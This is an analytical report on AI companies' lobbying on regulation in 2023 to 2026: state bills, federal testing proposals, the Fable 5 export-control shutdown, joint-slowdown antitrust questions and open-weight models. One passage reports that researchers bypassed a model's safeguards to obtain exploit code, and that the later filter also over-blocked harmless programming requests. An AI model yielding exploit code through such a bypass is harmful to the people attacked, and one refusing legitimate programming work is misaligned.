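| OpenAI | Opposed, 21 August | Asked Newsom in August to accept federal or European commitments instead; welcomed the signed law | Supported at signing, December |
| Anthropic | Support if amended, 23 July; benefits "likely outweigh" costs, 21 August | Endorsed, 8 September | Criticized the first version in June; supported at signing |
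| Google | Opposed, June | Left the public argument mostly to trade groups | Left the public argument mostly to trade groups |
| Meta | Opposed, June | Lobbied against it; called the signed law a positive step | No prominent statement |
| Microsoft | Wrote to lawmakers; The Markup counts it as opposed | Left the public argument mostly to trade groups | Left the public argument mostly to trade groups |
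| xAI | Musk in favor, 26 August | No prominent statement | No prominent statement |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed, 2 August | Objected to a state regulating how developers build models | Opposed |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law. It was less supportive of RAISE. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, answered that it did not apply to small companies. Clark's complaint is some evidence that Anthropic was not trying to burden its smaller rivals.

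OpenAI's record on SB 53 is less consistent than the company now suggests. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. His letter named no bill, but SB 53 was then before the legislature. A year later, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" both SB 53 and RAISE. That fits the company's statements after the governors signed the bills better than its actions while the legislature was considering SB 53.

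### OpenAI's turn against pre-approval

By May 2025 Altman had dropped his 2023 call for licensing. On 8 May he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a company released a powerful model would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies enter a voluntary partnership with the federal government and that Congress, in return, protect them from state AI laws. Overriding state laws with a federal one is called preemption. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year. In May, the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had opposed the ban in the New York Times, arguing that Congress should first set a national transparency standard.

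Politics probably explains much of OpenAI's change. In 2023, senators wanted to hear AI companies offer to accept licenses. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety immediately after returning to office. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "total reversal in the US federal stance." That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable, low-cost open-weight model, which made any delay seem riskier to American developers.

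The moat theory can't easily explain the timing. OpenAI had a larger position to protect in 2025 than in 2023, with far more users, yet it gave up on the one rule that would have controlled who could enter the market. Preemption does fit the other meaning of regulatory capture, in which an industry loosens the rules on itself. A single federal law could also help small companies, which can't afford to study fifty sets of rules. But OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement in March, so the states would have lost their power to impose duties before Congress had imposed any.

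### David Sacks and Anthropic

In an essay published in October 2025, Clark wrote that he was an optimist about AI but also deeply afraid of it. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied on 14 October that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

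Clark answered that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and convinced it of the need for a federal standard. In a longer statement a week later, Amodei wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic would gain nothing by damaging startups because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

Amodei is right that the law Anthropic endorsed burdens Anthropic and leaves startups nearly untouched. His point about customers is weaker, because a company could want many startups to buy its models and few to build competing ones. Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's influence. Hardly any of the 781 bills that OpenAI counted dealt with catastrophic risk from advanced models, which was the focus of the regulation Anthropic had campaigned for.

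A more careful version of the accusation would be harder to answer. Anthropic sells itself as the safe choice, so public fear of AI may help its sales even if no law passes. Its repeated warnings of catastrophe may also lead to stricter laws than it asked for, which would burden startups more than Anthropic. But that could happen even if the warnings were sincere. Sacks had commercial ties of his own as a co-founder of Craft Ventures, which invests in technology startups.

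### Money for the 2026 elections

The two camps then put money into the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that wants one national AI policy instead of separate state rules, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million and reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave or pledged $50 million. The group chose Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates who favored the industry.

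Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future had raised more than six times as much by the end of 2025.

Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman paid for the same campaign, though under the moat theory they should have been on opposite sides. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups and had warned that rules would entrench big technology companies. Brockman helped found OpenAI, the company those startups would most need protection from if the theory were right. Both donors would benefit from lighter regulation, whatever it did to competition between them.

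The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He had his own reasons to oppose those laws, so the donation doesn't show that anyone bought the order.

### What researchers have found

Most research on how AI companies influence policy describes them as weakening rules or avoiding them. The best-documented study, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), draws on 17 anonymous interviews held in January and February 2024 with mostly American experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the experts then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

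| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Obstructing official procedures | 1 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

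Most of the experts interviewed feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and in two of them the expert doubted it. One said that developers had not yet made enough money from their products to be thinking about protecting their market from competitors. The other thought a regulatory barrier hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them. This is the most plausible commercial motive for Anthropic's support of SB 1047.

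The interviews collected seventeen experts' opinions rather than counting instances of lobbying. They took place before the fight over SB 1047, but what companies did next was mostly consistent with what the experts had said. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

Smaller developers also lobbied. Two of the experts cited Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a clause in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the company.

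Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that the language of safety can weaken rules. Companies describe tests for dangerous abilities as rigorous enough to justify trusting their voluntary commitments, but also say the science is too new for binding law. Companies have also cited the benefits of open release when asking for exemptions. Google wanted open-source software left out of the AI Act, and the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions throughout SB 1047. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or the companies insincere.

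One of the paper's main examples of resistance to binding rules is Anthropic's remark that the newness of the field is "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." The example is awkward because the remark comes from the August 2024 letter in which Anthropic judged that SB 1047 was probably worth its costs. Anthropic's July letter would have been a better example. It used the same argument to ask California to give up most enforcement before a disaster, and lawmakers gave the company much of what it wanted.

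*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles, and found that the claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common arguments. The count depends on what journalists chose to report.

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends the older view that new technology laws entrench incumbents, because companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He would rather leave AI to general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence. Companies did shape the rules in California, as he would expect, but mainly to make them lighter. SB 53 requires so much less than SB 1047 did that it would do little to keep out new competitors.

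*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It recorded the evidence that each comment cited but not the policy the comment favored, so it doesn't show which way companies push. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, which is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies leave much of the detailed argument to the groups that represent them.

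## Binding rules and a joint slowdown: what AI developers asked for in 2026

The state laws of 2025 mostly require AI developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed that Congress go further and require outside testing of the most capable models. OpenAI would have let the developer decide whether to release a model that did badly in testing, while Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block the release.

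In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic no longer thought disclosure was enough. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have produced paperwork and missed the real risks. He wrote that the risks were now "clearly here," and his main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find flaws in software could threaten the financial system and critical infrastructure.

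This fits what Anthropic told California in 2024, when it asked the state to drop most pre-harm enforcement. But Anthropic's market position had also changed. It did not lead the market in 2024, and by May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The timing therefore fits a growing danger and a growing commercial advantage equally well.

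### Testing with and without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests some models by agreement with their developers. Congress would first give CAISI permanent legal status, more money and freedom to hire quickly. Once CAISI had enough experts, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments." The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model anyway. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

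In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) judged this requirement closer to advisory than mandatory. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits would still restrain developers, but neither can undo a catastrophe. The deadline weakens the requirement further. If CAISI can finish ten evaluations a year on time and developers submit fifteen models, five go on sale untested. Congress could cause this by underfunding the office, without repealing anything. Khan suggested that a missed deadline trigger a short extension instead of automatic permission.

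OpenAI wrote that its framework should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law." Khan found nothing in the proposal to guarantee this. A startup that grew into the top tier would still have to pay for tests and audits, and OpenAI had not said where that tier began or who would bear the cost.

Khan was more concerned about who would design the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Companies that help design the measure will influence which models the government considers dangerous, even if the statute is neutral. The government could reduce its dependence on them by doing the assessments itself. Khan thought this was feasible because there are only about five leading developers. OpenAI proposed a new industry of private assessors certified by CAISI.

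Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, together with Amodei's essay. The framework covers the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each large developer would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law passing. The evaluator would get the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk reports, then publish an opinion on whether the developer had judged the risks correctly. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

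Anthropic offered several ways to stop a dangerous model without choosing among them. An agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release further models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The agency might have to wait for a specific failure, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It might also have to ask a court to act. These options are weaker than the licensing Altman proposed in 2023, since a developer would not need permission in advance. Amodei's essay sounds stricter than the framework because he compared AI models to aircraft, and an airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it.

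The two companies also disagreed about preemption. OpenAI wanted its federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic said Congress should leave state laws alone unless the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Khan warned that OpenAI's version could leave a gap of several years, because Congress can cancel a state law in a day but the tests and assessors that would replace it don't exist yet.

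Each proposal had a clause that could commercially benefit the company that wrote it. OpenAI wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier models that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. This would favor developers that already work with CAISI, as OpenAI does. Anthropic wanted official channels for reporting distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a real safety concern because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also lets competitors catch up cheaply.

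Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would revive the accusation that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Two days later the government took Anthropic's best models off the market.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 2 June, the day OpenAI published its blueprint, President Trump signed an executive order that asked less of developers than either company had proposed. It invited them to show the government their most capable models before release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House had called off a signing ceremony on 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness, then cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the final text kept early access voluntary and barred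 anyone from reading it as a licensing requirement. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI also wanted a civilian office in charge, whereas the order gave the evaluations to the National Security Agency.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defense against cyberattacks. On 12 June the government sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either version. It did so under export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone.

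Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so its competitors and the government could check it.

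The government explained itself mostly through unnamed officials. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one said that the company had been unwilling to address the problem and had lost the administration's trust. The relationship was already bad. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove, citing Politico, adds that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

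The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for testing.

The order hurt the company that had asked for regulation and left its competitors alone. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 stayed on the market throughout, although Anthropic said they could also do what had alarmed the government. A hostile administration controlled the regulator and used it against one of the industry's largest firms, whereas Stigler expected an industry to gain control of its regulator. Executives who hoped that a power to block models would mainly stop competitors had good reason to doubt it.

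This doesn't show that Anthropic never wanted protection, because companies can misjudge the rules they ask for. The order also wasn't the rule Anthropic had proposed. Amodei had asked for tests by third parties, limits on the agency's discretion and safeguards against political favoritism, and the order included none of these. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would obey the order but disagreed with it. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Repeating this on the day it lost its best product is only modest evidence of sincerity, because the process Anthropic described would probably have saved Fable. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai read the essay and the statement together to see how far the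 order exposed a gap between the company's safety claims and its interests.

After June, Anthropic also had a stronger commercial reason to want a law. It had filed for an initial public offering, and Bove notes that the possibility of another shutdown could hinder it. Philip Morris said it wanted predictable rules partly because that motive sounded believable. Anthropic could support the same claim by pointing to the eighteen days it had gone without its main product.

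The effects soon reached OpenAI, which on 26 June released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news," and the company waited until July for approval of a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the United States now has licensing in practice, without a law and under a framework that the administration finished in August but refused to publish. The think tank is liberal and often criticizes the president, but the events it describes are hard to reconcile with an order that had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

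A system like this could still shield established companies from competition. A new developer has no team in Washington and no spare computing power to lend to government testers, so the promises Anthropic made under pressure could become a barrier to entry for everyone else. The think tank feared instead that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which his family had invested. This would protect the company with the best political connections, whatever its size.

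### The FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's September call

On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would write into law the government's power to stop a model. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favors the bill, describes it as the successor to a draft of nearly 300 pages that drew heavy criticism for overriding state laws. In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

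The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose heavier duties on larger developers. The largest would need regular assessments by private evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. In 2023 OpenAI had wanted the government to license the developers themselves. To get a license under the bill, an evaluator would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It would lose the license if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous and it had not warned of the problem. That would give evaluators a reason to be strict, although the bill would also protect them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes.

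The standard they would apply is less strict than it sounds, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, so it could pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion. The safety group ARI objected that the bill left this calculation to the developers, who profit from a release. The licensed evaluators would review it, but a developer is unlikely to be neutral about the benefits of its own product.

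An evaluator that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it. The Secretary of Commerce, on finding such a risk, could immediately suspend the model, even if a company used it only internally. The developer could then demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could appeal to a federal court. Disobeying the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), this would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That would make it harder to repeat what happened to Fable, although a future administration might argue that the limit did not apply to export controls imposed on national security grounds.

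Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said it covered only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill drew sharper criticism for preempting state laws. ARI pointed out that the preemption would take effect immediately and never expire, while the market for evaluators would take years to develop.

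On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In a post, Chris Lehane cited a jump in capabilities and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. This was a large change from the voluntary partnership OpenAI had proposed in 2025, but the company could still oppose government approval before release, as Altman had that May. Lehane referred Congress to the June blueprint, under which the government tests models but the developer decides whether to release them. He did not endorse the FRONTIER Act by name, but wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar."

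He also announced support for four California bills, including two on the independence and qualifications of AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. The four bills had already passed the legislature and awaited the governor's signature, so OpenAI's support came too late to shape them, though it may have made a veto less likely.

The Massachusetts legislature was considering a safety bill for frontier AI that included outside audits. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act, a similar Illinois law called SB 315, and "independent audits in the frontier safety legislation" in Massachusetts. He claimed support for the whole of the first three laws, but only for the audits in the Massachusetts bill. His wording is best read literally, because a company can back audits while lobbying to weaken or remove other provisions, and because his account of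 SB 53 was more favorable to OpenAI than the company's record justified. His statement therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI supported or opposed the entire Massachusetts bill. He also wrote that OpenAI would rather have Congress require such assessments than the states.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Anthropic had spent the summer asking for a power to block dangerous models, but the draft made that power difficult to use.

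| Proposal | Who checks the models | Who can stop one | State laws on the same risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI, plus private assessors it certifies | Only the developer | Overridden |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Independent evaluators, perhaps licensed | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Kept unless the federal law is very strong |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterward | Mostly overridden |
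| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Mostly overridden, including orders to suspend a model |

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collected safety advocates' objections. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a license or have to meet any official standard. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge, who would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm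 of leaving the model in use.

The preemption clause would have made this worse by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that getting a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder under Anthropic's bill than with no new law. The Commerce Department also could not have written stricter standards later, so any improvement would have needed another act of Congress.

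Some of this was already in the June framework, where Anthropic listed court enforcement as one possible safeguard against overreach and licensing evaluators as something to explore. But Anthropic also said in June that states should keep their full powers unless Congress passed something rigorous. In the October draft, it chose the lighter option on both evaluators and courts and still overrode the states, which is the clearest contradiction between what it said publicly and what it proposed privately.

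The advocates accused Anthropic of writing weak rules for itself, whereas David Sacks had accused it a year earlier of using fear to burden startups. Both were charges of regulatory capture, but the draft supports the advocates' charge more than Sacks's, because a rule that is easy to satisfy does little to keep anyone out. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have asked for expensive licensed evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act does.

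Hashim read the draft as a sign that Anthropic's business interests had won out over its concern for safety, but also as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. The officials' decision to take Fable offline explains that fear. If they had needed to convince a judge first, they would probably have failed, because weaker models could do the same things. But the same requirement would slow down an honest official in a real emergency. Hashim also thought parts of the draft were better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

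Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. He thus conceded the point on preemption but left open whether Anthropic still wanted judges to decide every case without deference. A draft written for legislators is usually better evidence of what a company would accept than a framework written for the public. But Anthropic may also have written this draft to get through a divided Congress, in which case it reflects the company's estimate of Congress as much as its own wishes.

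### Slowing down together

In his September post, Lehane also wrote that AI companies needed shared standards for when development should "slow or stop," and that OpenAI would work on voluntary standards with other developers whether or not the government helped. By contrast, all the bills described so far would have the government make the rules. Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the law, because such an agreement works much like a cartel.

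Members of a cartel raise their profits by all producing less than they would if they competed. A joint slowdown by AI developers would limit the pace of improvement instead of the number of units sold, but it could raise profits in a similar way. Suppose two developers equally share a market worth $40 billion a year, and each can train a better model for $8 billion. If both do, they still split the market equally, but each has spent $8 billion. If only one does, it takes three-quarters of the market.

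| Who trains a new model | First developer keeps | Second developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Only the first | $22 billion | $10 billion |
| Neither | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Each developer earns more by training the model, whatever the other does, so both train it and each keeps $12 billion. If they agreed to stop, each could keep $20 billion. Their customers would pay the same as before and wait longer for a better model.

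The same table applies to the safety problem. Even if both developers believe the next model could be dangerous, each loses $2 billion in the example by holding back, whatever the other does. Only an agreement lets them both stop without taking that loss. An agreement to prevent a disaster could therefore have the same terms as an agreement to save money on research.

The companies do not always gain from slowing down. If better models would expand the market from $40 billion to $60 billion, two developers that both trained would keep $22 billion each, $2 billion more than if they agreed to stop. Companies gain less from such a pact when their industry is growing faster, so a slowdown in a fast-growing industry would be better evidence of real fear than one in a stagnant industry. A third developer outside the agreement could also take customers from both. The Montreal Protocol solved that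 problem for CFC makers by having governments enforce the limits.

American courts rarely accept the argument that competition is dangerous as a defense in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and claimed that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a private group could not decide otherwise. However, companies may ask the government to restrict competition. The Court established this in 1961 in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers, the same rivalry that Stigler studied. AI developers can therefore lobby for a compulsory slowdown, even though it would be illegal for them to arrange one among themselves.

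Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks between companies about safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Which of them is right depends partly on what the companies would discuss. OpenAI had itself asked for "legal certainty" in its June blueprint so that developers could share evaluation methods, warnings about attackers and lessons from accidents. Sharing a way to test for dangerous abilities doesn't restrict any company's output, so Altman's view is reasonable there. Relying on it would be much riskier legally for an agreement to delay the next model, which would restrict output.

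On 18 September, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. A cartel would harm subscribers, since they would pay the same price for products that improved more slowly. But the plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and executives who say similar things in public may each just hope that the others will slow down first. A company that seeks a waiver before talking to its competitors is also unlikely to be conspiring with them, though the request suggests that its lawyers saw a risk.

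When the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could be hard to confine to safety, because companies that discuss delaying a dangerous model are also discussing when competing products will go on sale. Regulators could use guidance to separate safety decisions from commercial ones, for example by accepting a pause that ends when a model passes a published test but rejecting one that lasts a fixed number of months. But guidance would bind only the agencies that issued it, so customers could still sue. Companies that wanted full protection for a joint slowdown would need Congress to authorize it.

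## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

A joint slowdown works only if every strong developer takes part. In 2026 the developers most likely to stay out were Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, which lets customers run the models without buying access from the developer. Companies that sell access to closed models lose income to these rivals. Some closed-model companies also argue that open models are harder to keep safe, and in July 2026 the industry publicly disputed whether that argument was a pretext for protecting their income.

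### Why a free model hurts companies that sell access

A closed developer charges by the token, a fragment of text. Suppose it spends $2 billion training a model and sells the output at $10 per million tokens, of which $4 pays for computing. The other $6 goes toward the training bill, so the developer has to sell about 333 trillion tokens to recover it. The cloud companies that host an open-weight model did not pay to train it, and competition among them might bring its price down to $5. If customers will pay only $2 more for a better closed model, the closed developer can charge $7 and has to sell twice as many tokens to recover its training bill.

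It can charge $10 only until an open model catches up. To recover the $2 billion, it would have to sell 111 trillion tokens a month during a three-month lead, or half as many a month during a six-month lead.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured closed models' lead over open ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January at four months. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true lead may be longer.

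The gap was much wider in 2023, when a Google engineer wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat. SemiAnalysis, which published his memo, has since scored Llama 2, Meta's open model of that year, at little more than half the level of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October 2026, it scored 55 on one widely used index, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and cost twice as much. Willison (2026) adds in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, cost the same as Kimi.

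American companies use Chinese models widely. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives figures from a congressional investigation. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, so most of the money that American developers of closed models lost in these cases probably stayed with the customers and the companies that host the models.

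In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, so its ranking probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market.

### From Kimi K3 to the open letter

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. It performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. Four days later, Axios reported that the Trump administration was again looking for ways to keep American companies from using Chinese AI. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the options as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories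 on its Entity List, which would have cut Americans off from the laboratories' technology without a license.

On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies' shared position set them against startups and researchers, and that closed developers stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, thought the same accusation could apply here.

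On Friday 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies and groups published an open letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That is a fair description of their own products, though Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the biggest absentees from the letter and as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown.

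Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not. The two signatures are some evidence against the idea that every closed developer wanted to suppress open models, but the letter committed the companies to nothing and left them free to demand action against Chinese companies that copy their models. Google also rents out computing power, which people need to run open models.

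### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good." His main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that it would make no difference whether that government published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one a company trained in secret for the Chinese army.

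He was also afraid, though less so, that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems. Here he thought open models might be riskier, because developers can hardly monitor their use and can't withdraw them.

Banning American businesses from using them would not help, he argued, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." It would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal. He supported three other measures:

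1. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation. Training on another model's outputs takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thought the testing would have to be global, with China taking part.

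He agreed with the letter's signers that open models increase competition and give customers more control. But he disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defense takes years.

Amodei rejected the measure that would have protected Anthropic's American sales most directly. This is only moderate evidence of his motives, because by then most of the industry opposed a ban and officials were reportedly considering milder steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post on the dispute, called his statement ambiguous. Amodei opposed banning open models "as a category" but did not say what should happen to an open model that failed its test. Anthropic had asked in June for a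 power to block unsafe models, so presumably the developer could not release such a model.

### Could an open model pass the test?

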